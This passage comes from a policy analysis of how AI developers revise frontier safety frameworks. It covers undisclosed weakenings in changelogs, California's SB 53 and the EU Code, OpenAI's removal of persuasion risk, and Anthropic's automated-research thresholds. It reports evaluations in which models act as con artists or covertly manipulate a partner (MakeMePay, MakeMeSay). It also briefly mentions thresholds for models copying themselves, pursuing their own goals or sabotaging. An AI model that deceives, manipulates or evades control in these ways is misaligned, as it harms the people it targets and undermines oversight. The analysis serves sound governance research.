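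Companies also announced weakenings less clearly than strengthenings. On the strict reading, 70% of weakenings were silent, compared with 52% of strengthenings. The figures below are for the revisions that came with an account, with removals and relocations counted as weakenings.

| How the company reported the change | 187 weakenings | 54 strengthenings |
|---|---|---|
| Announced | 57 (30%) | 26 (48%) |
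| Partly announced | 69 (37%) | 12 (22%) |
| Silent | 61 (33%) | 16 (30%) |

For every weakening that companies clearly announced, there were about 2.3 that they did not clearly announce (130 ÷ 57). For strengthenings, the figure is about 1.1 (28 ÷ 26). Dividing the first figure by the second gives an odds ratio of 2.12, where 1 would mean no difference. If companies treated both kinds of change alike, a gap this large would arise by chance about 2% of the time (p = 0.022).

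The gap almost disappears on the lenient reading. Companies failed to mention 33% of weakenings and 30% of strengthenings, a difference that chance could easily produce (odds ratio 1.15, p = 0.74). But when they did mention a change, they made its direction clear for 68% of strengthenings (26 of 38) and only 45% of weakenings (57 of 126).

Zhu considers two explanations from the study of organisations. The first draws on the sociologist Diane Vaughan's work on the *Challenger* space shuttle disaster, which described how specialisation can stop anyone in an organisation from seeing the whole picture. On this account, the people who write a changelog record only the changes they had in mind. The second is that organisations present themselves to outsiders in one way and act in another, so they advertise what they add and say less about what they loosen. Zhu thinks only the second explanation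 fits the gap between weakenings and strengthenings.

The lenient figures suggest that both explanations may apply. If companies overlook a third of their changes regardless of direction, specialisation or haste would explain it. The second explanation is needed to account for their tendency to write that a rule was "adjusted" when it was loosened. A company can do this without intending to deceive anyone, since few people like to write that they are promising less.

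The p-value of 0.022 is also weaker evidence than it looks, because the test treats the changes as independent, while those in a single revision share a changelog written by the same few people. For that reason, Zhu avoids relying on this kind of test when comparing changelogs with prose. A better check is whether the gap appears within individual revisions, and it does in seven of the eight. Some of those seven rest on very few cases, though. OpenAI strengthened only two commitments and clearly announced one of them. If it had announced neither, the gap in its revision would have reversed.

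### How far to trust the numbers

The study's only author, Zhu, designed the codebook, had a hypothesis about the results and decided disputed cases. No other person coded the documents independently. A Claude model did the first pass, which raised six questions about the rules, and Zhu finalized the codebook a day later. All checks on the coding also used Claude models.

In those checks, Zhu had a model repeat the coding three times, re-examined all 249 commitments on which any run disagreed with the original code, and then had new instances of the model code the same commitments without seeing the earlier answers. The strict rate fell only from 67% to 64%, but the lenient rate fell from 53% to 30%, mostly because changes first coded as silent turned out to have a vague mention somewhere in the company's account. The claim that readers can't clearly identify about two thirds of changes is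 therefore much better supported than any estimate of how many the companies left out entirely.

Two other Claude models then coded a sample of fifty commitments. They agreed almost perfectly with Zhu about which changes were material. On whether a company had announced, partly announced or omitted a change, their agreement scores were 0.59 and 0.60, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. Both scores are below 0.667, the usual minimum for even tentative conclusions. Nearly all the disagreements were about whether a change was announced or partly announced, and the gap between weakenings and strengthenings depends on that distinction.

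Anthropic makes Claude, and its documents account for 165 of the 392 changes counted in the rates. The results don't show a bias in the company's favour, since weakenings made up 82% and 93% of the traced changes in its two revisions, compared with 75% overall. But a bias is still possible, and several versions of one model may share the same misreadings. Zhu has released the coding sheets and documents, so other people can check the coding by hand.

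Nobody has done a similar count for safety standards in other industries, such as aircraft maintenance, so we can't tell whether 64% is comparatively high or low.

### When xAI and Google DeepMind revised

While Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI were scoring twelve frameworks, xAI and Google DeepMind issued new versions of theirs, so the researchers could see how the revisions affected the scores.

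When xAI dropped its promise of outside testing, it also generally changed "would" to "may". The February 2025 version committed xAI to notifying law enforcement immediately in certain cases, but the August version said that it may do so. These edits lowered xAI's scores for outside checks, escalation procedures and information sharing.

Google DeepMind's 2025 revision had similar effects. Its earlier framework listed the information the company would use to monitor a model after release, including misuse incidents and the results of continued testing, while the later one referred only to "post-market monitoring". In the earlier version, the company also said it would update a model's safety case, a structured argument that the model is safe enough, as new tests and threat analyses came in. In the later one, it said it may do so "if deemed necessary". Stelling and colleagues also found looser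 threshold definitions and a new provision for weighing competitors' risks.

Google DeepMind announced that revision in a post headed "Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework". The revision strengthened seven commitments by Zhu's count and added others, but it also weakened, removed or relocated 17. A reader of the announcement could not have clearly identified any of those 17. Some agreement between the two studies is to be expected, because Zhu took some of the examples used to anchor the coding from the SaferAI paper.

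Stelling and colleagues argue that unless a company publishes a changelog and explains its changes, outsiders cannot easily tell whether it has corrected a badly calibrated commitment, changed only its public wording, or lowered its standards.

As a counter-example, they point to version 3 of Anthropic's policy, which removed the company's unilateral pause commitments and came with a long public explanation. They argue that it shows companies could revise more openly. But Zhu found a strict rate of 67% for the same revision. Anthropic explained its largest decision but did not list the smaller ones, such as dropping a promise to maintain a list of capabilities that might need stronger safeguards. Both studies are right, because a company can be candid about its main reason for a revision and still leave readers to find most of the individual edits.

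A vague commitment also makes later weakening harder to see. Stelling and colleagues note that a stated limit on acceptable risk lets outsiders notice when the company changes it. No company in their study scored above 25% for defining such a limit. If a company promises only to keep risk "acceptable", it can accept more risk without editing its framework, so the change won't appear in any changelog.

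### What the law requires

Some developers now have a legal duty to explain changes to their frameworks under California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, or SB 53 (California Legislature, *Senate Bill No. 53*, 2025). The Act took effect on 1 January 2026 and applies in full to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations.

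These companies must publish a framework, comply with it and review it at least once a year. If they make a "material modification", they must publish the modified framework and "a justification for that modification" within 30 days. The law doesn't define either phrase. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, also requires large developers to publish safety protocols.

In the European Union, the duty comes from the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). Working groups chaired by Matthias Samwald, Yoshua Bengio and Marietje Schaake wrote its chapter on safety and security. The Code is voluntary, and companies can sign it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, although signing is not conclusive proof.

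| | California's SB 53 | The EU Code |
|---|---|---|
| What the company must provide | The new framework and a justification | A changelog describing how and why the framework changed, with a version number and date |
| Deadline | 30 days after the change | Five business days after the company confirms the update |
| Who receives it | The public | The EU's AI Office, with nothing blacked out |
| Regular review | At least once a year | Every twelve months, or sooner if the company has reason to think the framework is inadequate or that it isn't following it |

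In the EU, the regulator sees more than the public does. The Future of Life Institute's *Code of Practice Explorer*, an online guide to the Code, shows that signatories commit to publishing only summarised versions of their frameworks, "as necessary". The AI Office could therefore receive a detailed changelog that the public never sees. The Code's regular reviews must cover any instances in which the company did not follow its framework, and why. That information would help anyone trying to judge a later change.

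In California, the public gets the justification directly, but a company could loosen a rule on the day it releases a model and publish its reasons 29 days later. The law doesn't specify how detailed the reasons must be, so a vague appeal to "our latest understanding of the risk" might be enough. It also doesn't require a list of what changed.

A company that breaks these rules can be fined up to $1 million per violation, which is 0.2% of the annual revenue of the smallest company the law fully covers. Legislators cut the maximum from $10 million before the bill passed, according to the California Legislature's analysis of the bill. They also removed a requirement for yearly outside audits, starting in 2030, of whether developers followed their own safety protocols, according to a California Assembly committee's analysis. The final law requires companies to describe how they approach the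 use of outside assessors, but doesn't require them to use any.

Only the state's Attorney General can sue, but a reader who finds an unexplained weakening can write to that office. Employees whose job is to assess or manage serious safety risks have legal protection if they report violations, so one who saw a company change a threshold without a justification could report it.

SB 53 also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about how a company manages catastrophic risk, unless they were reasonable and made in good faith. A company that justified a higher threshold by citing a trial it never ran would be taking a legal risk. A vague explanation such as "our latest understanding" carries much less legal risk, because it is hard to prove false.

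The law may even encourage companies to promise less. It fines developers that fail to comply with their own frameworks, so a company that deletes a commitment can no longer be fined for breaking it. Its lawyers might recommend the deletion whatever the evidence about the danger. Such an effect hasn't shown up in the counts so far. By Zhu's figures, weakenings made up 78% of the traced changes in revisions before the law took effect and 72% afterward.

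Disclosure hasn't visibly improved either. The strict rate was 60% for the three revisions before 1 January 2026 and 67% for the five after it. The two groups contain different companies, so the comparison is weak evidence of the law's effect. Only Anthropic and Google DeepMind appear in both. Anthropic's rate rose from 56% to 67%, while Google DeepMind's fell from 75% to 48%.

Regulators have had little time for enforcement. The European Commission gained its powers to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, including the powers to request information and recall a model, on 2 August 2026 (Future of Life Institute, *Overview of the Code of Practice*, 2025). In California, it remains legally unclear what counts as a violation of a company's own framework, according to Stelling and colleagues.

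### A justification, a list and a marked-up text

Suppose the developer from the earlier example, whose spring trial found that novices improved only at the easy steps, makes three changes in one revision. It raises its threshold from a doubling of novices' success to a tripling, stops paying an outside laboratory to check its results, and replaces "will" with "may" in its promise to retest each model every six months.

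A justification might describe the trial and explain why a doubling was the wrong threshold. That would be a good reason for the first change but not for the other two, and readers who saw only the justification would not know that the other two existed. A list would read "threshold raised from doubling to tripling; outside check removed; retesting now optional". Readers would then know what to ask about, but not why the company made the changes. A redline would show all three edits, perhaps among dozens of corrected commas and renumbered headings.

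| | Shows every change? | Shows the direction? | Gives the reason? | Shows the evidence? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Justification | Only those the company chooses to discuss | Sometimes | Yes | Rarely in full |
| List of changes | Yes, if the list is complete | Yes, if the company states it | Not necessarily | No |
| Redline | Yes | Readers have to work it out | No | No |

SB 53 requires a justification when a developer revises its framework, and the EU Code calls for a changelog that explains how and why the framework changed. Zhu argues that a developer can meet either duty by describing its changes in general terms. Zhu proposes that developers also be required to list each material change to a commitment and state whether it strengthens or weakens the commitment, in a form that readers can check against the text.

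The proposal would take companies little work, since a company that has just rewritten a policy presumably knows what it changed. Regulators could also check compliance easily. The AI Office already receives each update from the Code's signatories, and could compare the versions with the changelogs without any new law. Companies could comply even if they disagree with outsiders about risk, because they would only have to report what they changed.

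The company would decide which changes are material, and it might leave some out. This may be less serious than it sounds, because the coders in the study agreed closely on which changes were material. It could be harder to get companies to report fairly whether a change strengthened or weakened a commitment. In Zhu's data, 54 of the changes strengthened a commitment in one respect and weakened it in another, and a company could truthfully report each of them as an improvement by mentioning only the part that was strengthened.

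Zhu writes that a redline would automatically satisfy the proposed duty, but the duty includes stating the direction of each change, which a redline doesn't do. Anthropic published nothing stating the direction of two of the five changes in its redlined revision. Redlines also become hard to use when a company rewrites most of a document, because nearly everything is marked. Zhu acknowledges that a company might comply in form only, by marking every edit without pointing out the important ones. A list of changes with a redline attached would address both problems, since readers could find the changes in the list and use the redline to check that none were missing.

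Lists of changes are also of limited use if the earlier text disappears. Anthropic keeps a separate compliance framework, written with SB 53 in mind, and its changelog describes four versions issued between December 2025 and July 2026. By the time Zhu collected the documents, Anthropic had withdrawn the first three from the website that hosts them, so readers could see the listed changes but could not check whether the list was accurate or complete. Outside archives fill some of these gaps. The Midas Project, a nonprofit, logs edits to AI companies' policies, including unannounced ones.

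A complete list of changes with a reason for each would still leave out the evidence. If the developer in the example wrote "threshold raised because our spring trial found no improvement at the hardest step", readers would know what had changed and why, but not whether the trial had 12 participants or 200, whether they had the kind of skills a real attacker would have, or whether the company had run another trial with a different result. SB 53 lets companies black out parts of the documents they publish, for instance to protect public safety or trade secrets, as long as they describe what they removed and keep the full version for five years. But that rule applies only to what a company put in the document, so it doesn't require a company that left out its trial results to describe or keep them.

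## Did OpenAI have evidence for dropping persuasion?

On 15 April 2025, OpenAI removed persuasion from the dangers it tests for under its Preparedness Framework. This change is easier to examine than most because OpenAI announced it and gave a reason, which outsiders can compare with the persuasion results it had already published for several models.

### What worried OpenAI in 2023

In the beta version of the framework, OpenAI described persuasion risk as the danger that a model's articles, conversations or other content would convince people to change their beliefs or act on them. Strong persuasion usually takes a lot of human work, such as talking at length with a single voter or producing a polished podcast. A model could produce persuasive content up to its own skill level at almost no cost, so OpenAI graded models by the kind of human persuasion they could match.

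| Level | The model persuades about as well as | Why OpenAI drew the line there |
|---|---|---|
| Low | A low-quality article | Such articles are common and have little effect |
| Medium | Typical human work, such as an op-ed in a reputable outlet or a chat with an ordinary person | It would help biased journalists, campaigns and scammers, like a large, cheap and moderately skilled workforce |
| High | A "country-wide change agent" | It could dramatically affect elections |
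| Critical | Nothing human: it could get almost anyone to act against their natural interest | It could be a weapon for controlling states, extracting secrets and interfering with democracy |

OpenAI could not release a model that still scored High with its safeguards in place. But there is no agreed way to compare a chatbot's persuasiveness with that of a country-wide change agent, so nobody could say exactly where Medium ended and High began.

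The category also covered deception and social engineering (tricking people into handing over money, secrets or access). OpenAI said it chose its four categories in an effort to find the minimal set of tripwires for any catastrophe it could reasonably envision. It expected the list to grow, but sixteen months later it removed persuasion.

### What the tests found

OpenAI's most direct evidence came from experiments on people. In the *GPT-4o System Card* (2024), a report on the model's tests and safeguards, the company compared political articles and chatbots produced by GPT-4o with articles by professional writers. The model's content was more persuasive in three of twelve comparisons, but not overall.

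A second experiment tested the model's voice on more than 3,800 people in US states with safe Senate races. GPT-4o's audio clips shifted opinion 78% as much as clips made by people, and its conversations 65% as much as conversations with a person. A week later, the measured effects were close to zero (0.8% for the conversations and −0.72% for the clips). Using thresholds it had set beforehand, OpenAI rated the voice Low and the text just above the threshold for Medium. Every other category was Low, so GPT-4o's overall rating of Medium was due to persuasion alone.

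Later tests moved away from measuring changes of mind. OpenAI's *o3-mini System Card*, published in January 2025, used posts from ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people state an opinion and invite others to argue against it. Human graders scored replies by models and by forum users from 1 to 5. Replies from o3-mini and two other OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o1, beat a randomly chosen human reply about 80 to 90% of the time. OpenAI concluded that o3-mini was about as persuasive as people, did not outperform top human writers and did not reach High.

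This test shows which argument a grader preferred, but not how far either argument would have changed the view of the person who wrote the post, so a model could win every comparison without changing anyone's mind.

The o3-mini tests also included two games in which GPT-4o played the victim. In MakeMePay, the model plays a con artist who tries to get money from someone just given $100. A version of o3-mini without safeguards got a payment in 79% of conversations, but collected only 9% of the money available. In MakeMeSay, the model tries to get its partner to say a secret word without noticing the trick, and o3-mini succeeded 73% of the time.

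OpenAI's *GPT-4.5 System Card*, from February 2025, describes no persuasion tests besides those two games. GPT-4.5 won MakeMeSay 72% of the time and got a payment in 57% of the MakeMePay games, often by asking for just $2 or $3. OpenAI rated the model Medium for persuasion and wrote that it was "currently reconsidering" how to assess persuasion risk. The company explained that real risk also depends on how people personalise content, distribute it at scale and present it over time. The influence operations it had caught on its own platform often relied on repeated exposure or emotional reliance, which neither game tested.

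About seven weeks before it dropped persuasion, OpenAI had said publicly that its tests missed much of the danger, but it had not said that the danger was smaller than it once thought.

### What version 2 changed

The new version removed persuasion. In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), which announced the change, OpenAI wrote that it would instead handle the risk through limits on using its tools for political campaigning or lobbying, investigations of misuse, and its Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave.

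In the framework, OpenAI added that many persuasion problems need societal solutions. It pointed to its work on C2PA, a group that sets standards for recording where media came from, and to its support for state bills on the same subject. It also wrote that the framework covers only risks that meet a specific definition of severe harm, and that persuasion did not fit the criteria.

The criteria were themselves new, and OpenAI credited Meta's framework as part of the inspiration for them. A risk becomes a tracked category if it is:

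- plausible, meaning that someone can identify a causal path from frontier AI to severe harm;
- measurable, meaning that tests can closely track the potential for that harm;
- severe, meaning that it could cause severe harm as the framework defines it;
- net new, meaning that nobody could bring about the same outcome, at that scale or cost, with the tools of about 2021;
- instantaneous or irremediable, meaning that people feel the harm at once, or that no feasible measure could prevent it once it is under way.

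OpenAI did not say which of these criteria persuasion failed. It attached the footnote defining severe harm to its sentence about persuasion, which suggests that severity was the problem. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, concluded from the same text that only the requirement of instantaneous or irremediable harm could explain the exclusion.

OpenAI's other measures against persuasion risk were not new either. Its February report on GPT-4.5 had already listed safety training on political persuasion, dedicated monitoring, and investigations of influence operations. Those continued, but OpenAI stopped rating persuasion risk before each release and dropped the rule that a High rating would stop a release. Neither the Model Spec nor the usage rules, as OpenAI described them, set a level of persuasive skill at which the company would hold a model back.

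### Persuasion against the five criteria

Persuasion probably met the plausibility requirement, since OpenAI had itself described how it could lead to harm. A model that holds convincing conversations with millions of people could run scams or influence a national vote.

Severity depends on how a model's persuasive ability is used. If fraudsters used a model to take $20,000 each from ten million people, the damage would be $200 billion, which reaches the hundreds of billions in the definition. OpenAI could reasonably have found that many successful frauds far-fetched, but it published no such analysis. Election manipulation fits the definition badly because it could do great damage to a country without killing thousands of people or costing any sum that an economist could calculate. The beta named elections and democracy as what was at stake, while the 2025 definition measures harm in deaths,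 injuries and dollars.

OpenAI's best reason for dropping persuasion was that the risk is hard to measure. It could measure whether a reader preferred one argument to another, but it had no test that closely tracked the chance of a stolen election or a wave of fraud, as it had admitted in February. However, the framework also includes Research Categories, which OpenAI created for capabilities that could contribute to severe harm but need more study before anyone can measure them rigorously. A risk that meets every criterion except measurability belongs there, and OpenAI left persuasion out of that list too.

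Whether persuasion was net new depends on skill and cost. Political campaigns hired canvassers and criminals ran scam call centres long before 2021, and OpenAI's experiments had found GPT-4o no better than people at persuasion. But the criterion also covers whether anyone could have produced the outcome at that cost. A model that is 65% as effective as a human in conversation, and costs almost nothing to run, offers persuasion at a price no campaign could get in 2021. On the evidence public at the time, OpenAI could have judged this criterion either way.

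OpenAI had some support on the last criterion. Opinions changed by GPT-4o's voice had mostly reverted within a week, and other people can argue back in the meantime. Fraud is different because the victim loses the money at once and may never recover it.

Mowshowitz's deeper objection was that persuasion might be impossible to reverse, because the people it worked on would no longer want to reverse it. Someone who talks to a system at the Critical level could come away convinced, among other things, that the system is harmless. He thought the problem would begin well below that level.

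No published result suggested that any model in 2025 was close to this, but OpenAI's framework is meant to prepare for abilities that models do not yet have. It sets a Critical threshold for AI that carries out research on its own at superhuman level, which no model could do either. OpenAI still included self-improvement in the framework, so the lack of a model with dangerous persuasive ability shouldn't have ruled out persuasion.

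OpenAI could also have divided persuasion, as it did model autonomy, which it split into self-improvement, now a tracked category, and two kinds of autonomous action, now Research Categories. Persuasion covered political influence, scams and social engineering, which meet the five criteria to different degrees. The definition of one Research Category, Long-range Autonomy, mentions successful social engineering attacks, but OpenAI didn't explain why it didn't include the other parts of persuasion in a category.

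### The critics and OpenAI's best case

Goldman and Kahn (2025) collected reactions the next day in the *Fortune* article *OpenAI updated its safety framework*. Courtney Radsch, a senior fellow at Brookings, objected that the decision ignored context, since persuasion might be extremely dangerous to children, people who know little about AI, or people living under authoritarian governments. Much of this harm falls below OpenAI's bar for severity, so her objection is really to the bar itself. Shyam Krishna of RAND Europe was more neutral, and saw the change as a move toward treating persuasion as a matter for society, regulators and OpenAI's existing usage rules.

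Oren Etzioni, a former head of the Allen Institute for AI, called the downgrade a mistake, given how persuasive the models were becoming. He wondered whether OpenAI was simply chasing revenue, but offered no evidence about its motive. The change didn't obviously open a new market, because OpenAI kept its limits on political campaigning. Dropping persuasion may have saved effort, since experiments on thousands of people are slow. In the same revision, OpenAI wrote that more frequent releases required tests it could run at scale, but it didn't give this as a reason for dropping persuasion.

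Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology worried that companies would stop prioritising risks just as their models were getting close to posing them. OpenAI's ratings offer limited support for this. Persuasion stayed at Medium from GPT-4o to GPT-4.5, and OpenAI's *Deep research System Card* (2025) rated the company's web research tool Medium in all four categories, so persuasion was not visibly closer than the others to blocking a release. But the Medium band ran from the persuasiveness of an ordinary op-ed to just short of that of a country-wide change agent, so a model could have become much more persuasive without any change in its rating.

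An AI safety researcher outside OpenAI told Goldman and Kahn anonymously that he thought it reasonable to deal with malicious persuasion through terms of service, because testing for it before release is difficult and the risk is more amorphous and ambivalent than that of a chemical attack. Persuasion can also do good, as in research at Cornell and MIT where conversations with a chatbot led people to question conspiracy theories. A company can train a model to refuse questions about nerve agents and lose little, but a model that refused to argue a case would be much less useful to students, lawyers and charities.

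OpenAI could have taken this defence further. A terrorist who gets a model's help needs to succeed only once, so the developer has to prevent that help in advance. An influence operation needs thousands of conversations spread over weeks, and each one gives the developer another chance to detect it. Monitoring after release is therefore much better suited to influence operations than to terrorism. That would be a good reason to move persuasion out of the framework, if the monitoring works. OpenAI has published reports on operations it caught, but these can't show how many it missed. A test in which outsiders ran mock influence campaigns and OpenAI tried to detect them would have been more informative, but OpenAI cited no such test.

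### Nuclear and radiological weapons

The same revision moved nuclear and radiological weapons from the tracked categories to the Research Categories, and OpenAI gave fuller reasons for this change. It said that building a working nuclear weapon takes classified knowledge, fissile material and specialised equipment, and that nobody can fully study the risk outside a classified setting. OpenAI thought nuclear risks were likely to be far more severe than radiological ones, and it promised to prioritise research on nuclear risks and consult US national security officials.

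OpenAI had also published results on nuclear and radiological risk. For its o3-mini report, ten experts in the field held 123 conversations with a version of the model that had not been trained to refuse requests. They rated 61 conversations Low, 54 Medium and 8 High, and further expert reviews lowered all eight High ratings. OpenAI concluded that the version with safeguards could not meaningfully help anyone build a nuclear or radiological weapon, but warned that it had used no classified information. Readers can see which criterion caused the problem, what evidence existed and where OpenAI moved the risk. Mowshowitz, who harshly criticized the persuasion decision, was content with this change.

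This explanation doesn't cover radiological weapons, though. Scarce fissile material is an obstacle to building a nuclear bomb, but a radiological weapon only has to spread radioactive material, which is found in hospitals and industry. OpenAI's own test questions for GPT-4.5 covered the illicit acquisition of both medical and industrial radioactive sources. OpenAI called radiological risks "related but distinct" and gave no separate reason for moving them.

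Anthropic made a similar change with less explanation. Version 3.0 of its policy, released on 24 February 2026, removed radiological and nuclear risks. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund found no reason for this in the new policy, but suggested that Anthropic may have come to see these risks as unlikely to cause a catastrophe. Version 3.0 also removed references to cyber operations, which Anthropic had been assessing without making them a formal category, and added a category for sabotage by AI models.

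Williams and Freund's guess is sensible, and OpenAI's points about classified knowledge and fissile material would support it. But readers who accept it are supplying reasons on Anthropic's behalf, as judges did for government agencies in 1935. They also can't tell whether Anthropic ran tests, consulted experts or only tidied up a list.

Commercial pressure is a weak explanation for this edit too. If no model was close to helping with a nuclear weapon, the old commitment delayed no release and required little beyond some testing. Dropping such a commitment without explanation is poor practice, but it is weaker evidence about motive than silently dropping one that was holding up a product.

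### What other developers and regulators did

Mowshowitz had praised the beta for tracking persuasion and noted that similar frameworks at other companies did not, so dropping the category brought OpenAI closer to its competitors.

After OpenAI dropped persuasion, Google DeepMind added a capability threshold for harmful manipulation, covering models that could substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations. It did so in the September 2025 revision that weakened many of its other commitments.

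Goldman and Kahn reported that some members of the European Parliament objected when a draft of the EU's Code of Practice made testing for disinformation risks voluntary. The final Code, published in July 2025, lists harmful manipulation among the four risks that signatories must always assess, alongside weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control over AI. OpenAI signed it, so it has to assess manipulation for the EU's regulator even though it dropped the subject from its own framework.

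Google DeepMind's decision shows that a developer can include a manipulation threshold in a framework about severe harm. The decision is not independent evidence that the hazard is severe, because the company may have been following the Code.

Researchers also showed that experiments on people remain feasible. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), published three months after OpenAI's change, reports an experiment in which 8,913 participants discussed nine divisive topics with ten models. The average shift in opinion ranged from 1.83 points for the least persuasive model to 2.36 for the most persuasive. The gap is so small that it would have been hard to set a threshold on this test that separated dangerous models from ordinary ones. That supports OpenAI's doubts about measurement, though a Research Category is meant to solve this kind of problem.

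### Can AI now out-persuade experts?

The strongest evidence came more than a year after the decision. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) describes four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. Several of the researchers work at the UK government's AI Security Institute. In the first three experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted by text with an AI model or a person who tried to persuade them, and rated their agreement again. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

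The human debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the topics, spent about eight paid hours preparing, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

| Human persuaders | Shift in opinion compared with the control (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
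| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| 56 elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 43 of those debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The coached debaters had practised against the AI that beat them and studied what it would have written in their place. They improved slightly, but the improvement could have been due to chance. The researchers' estimates for individual persuaders were all at or below the average for AI.

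AI's advantage seems to come from volume. It sent 294-word messages almost instantly, while the debaters averaged 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited the AI to human message length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared, and the number of checkable claims it made per conversation fell from about 37 to 12. Accuracy mattered little, since participants could hardly tell which partners had made false claims, and false claims were about as strongly associated with persuasion as true ones.

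In the fourth experiment, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with the control group, a conversation with AI raised the average gift by 21.3 pence, and a conversation with a canvasser from a firm that had worked for the charity raised it by 6.6 pence.

These results seriously weaken any claim that AI is only as persuasive as people, at least in text. They don't show that OpenAI misread its evidence in April 2025, because most of the models tested came later and the researchers used prompts chosen to make the models persuasive. But OpenAI had warned that its tests gave only lower bounds on persuasiveness, and the new results suggest how far above those bounds a well-prompted model may be.

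In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues resurveyed 2,782 participants from the first three experiments, five to ten months after their conversations, and found that the effects had faded. The effect of AI had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and that of the human persuaders from 7.3 to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. The effect on donations had disappeared when participants got a new £1 to divide. The study therefore supports critics of the decision on whether AI persuasion is net new, but OpenAI on whether its effects last.

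### From skill to mass harm

A persuasive model does mass harm only if it reaches many people who are willing to listen. Participants in these experiments volunteered, earned about £12 an hour and typically spent 14 minutes in conversation. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that this level of engagement is hard to reproduce outside a paid survey, and that how many people see a message often matters more than how persuasive it is.

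Suppose a campaign wants to move the average opinion of 50 million voters by one point just before a vote, and that the immediate effects in the study would hold in a real campaign. An AI that shifts opinion by 12.9 points per conversation would have to talk with about 3.9 million people, or nearly 8% of the electorate. Human canvassers, who shift it by 7.3 points, would need about 6.8 million conversations. At 14 minutes each and the £140 an hour that the study paid professionals, those would cost more than £220 million. The AI's conversations would cost little more than the computing.

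On these numbers, cheap AI removes the expense that used to limit this kind of campaign, but the campaign would still have to get 3.9 million people to spend 14 minutes talking politics with a stranger. Nobody has shown that a campaign could do that, and a rival campaign with the same AI might cancel out the effect. Fraud may be more worrying, since a scammer needs only a small share of the people contacted to respond, and the victim loses the money even if their opinion changes back the next day. But the experiments measured gifts of up to £1 to a well-known charity, which is very different from sending savings to a criminal.

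There is therefore good evidence that AI can be persuasive but little evidence about severe harm, and OpenAI said much the same of its own tests in February 2025. In the framework, OpenAI promised to review its tracked categories when it learned "significant new information", and an AI that consistently beats champion debaters surely qualifies. A good next study would measure whether the persuasive effects of repeated conversations add up, which Hackenburg and colleagues name as an open question.

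### What OpenAI left out

OpenAI wrote a new definition of what belongs in the framework and said that persuasion fell outside it. It did not claim that persuasion had proved less dangerous than it thought in 2023, or that its tests had shown the old levels to be wrong. A company is entitled to narrow a document's purpose, but doing so doesn't provide new evidence about the risk, which a justified reassessment requires.

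Better reasons were available. OpenAI had results suggesting that opinion changes fade quickly, a public admission that its tests didn't capture real influence operations, and a fair argument that monitoring suits this danger better than testing before release. It relied on none of them explicitly. Four things were missing from its explanation:

- the criterion that persuasion failed, and why;
- an analysis of the worst plausible cases, such as mass fraud, showing that they fall short of severe harm;
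- evidence that its monitoring catches influence operations and scams reliably enough to replace a limit on release;
- a reason for leaving persuasion out of the Research Categories, where nuclear weapons went after failing on measurement.

The last omission is the most damaging because OpenAI had created the milder option in the same document. The US road safety agency lost its case partly because it made a similar mistake, dropping its whole rule without considering whether to keep the part that worked.

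None of this shows that competition drove the decision. OpenAI announced the removal clearly and gave a reason but not the evidence to support it. In the invented figures used earlier, that combination is equally common among changes made under pressure and changes made on evidence. The explanation alone should therefore leave an observer who began at even odds still there. This doesn't yet take into account that OpenAI made the change shortly before it released its o3 model.

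## Did evidence drive the changes to capability thresholds and security rules?

A company can keep a danger in its framework and still loosen its rules by moving the point at which stronger safeguards begin. Anthropic's threshold for AI that automates AI research is a good case to study because the company has published every version of it and some of its reasons. The worry is that such AI could speed up progress so much that other dangers, such as help with weapons, arrive before anyone has prepared for them.

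### One threshold, five wordings

Anthropic's first policy, from 2023, had a cruder trigger, a model's ability to copy itself and survive without human help. In October 2024 the company demoted this trigger to a checkpoint that calls for more testing but not automatically for stronger safeguards. In the changelog of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the company explains that it had wanted "some threshold" in place while it learned more about the threats. It later came to believe that these abilities, at the levels it first considered, didn't call for stricter protection, but the changelog entry cites no study to support that belief.

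Anthropic added a threshold for automated research in the same revision, and has rewritten it four times since.

| Version | What meets the threshold | Anthropic's stated reason |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0, October 2024 | A model can significantly advance AI development | Rapid progress could outrun the company's ability to assess new risks |
| 2.1, March 2025 | First level: a model can fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at Anthropic. Second level: it can dramatically speed up the growth of AI capabilities | To clarify which abilities need more than the existing safeguards |
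| 3.0, February 2026 | A model could compress two years of 2018–2024 progress into one | Pre-set levels in general had proved ambiguous |
| 3.1, April 2026 | Models could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or progress is running (or the company expects it to run) at twice the pace it would have without AI's help | Readers had found version 3.0 unclear |
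| 3.4, July 2026 | As in 3.1, but the pace must also be twice the fastest sustained pace of the past | AI that only offsets a slowdown should not count |

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* made the biggest changes. Until then, Anthropic had to write an "affirmative case" once a model could do an entry-level researcher's job. The case would identify the most pressing risks from a model pursuing its own goals and explain how the company had reduced them. Version 3.0 has a single level, and Williams and Freund point out that it uses the wording Anthropic had previously used to interpret the old second level. Anthropic therefore removed the lower threshold and the affirmative case requirement attached to it. It now recommends that the whole industry make a "strong argument" for safety at the remaining level, and its own regular Risk Reports may include some of the same material.

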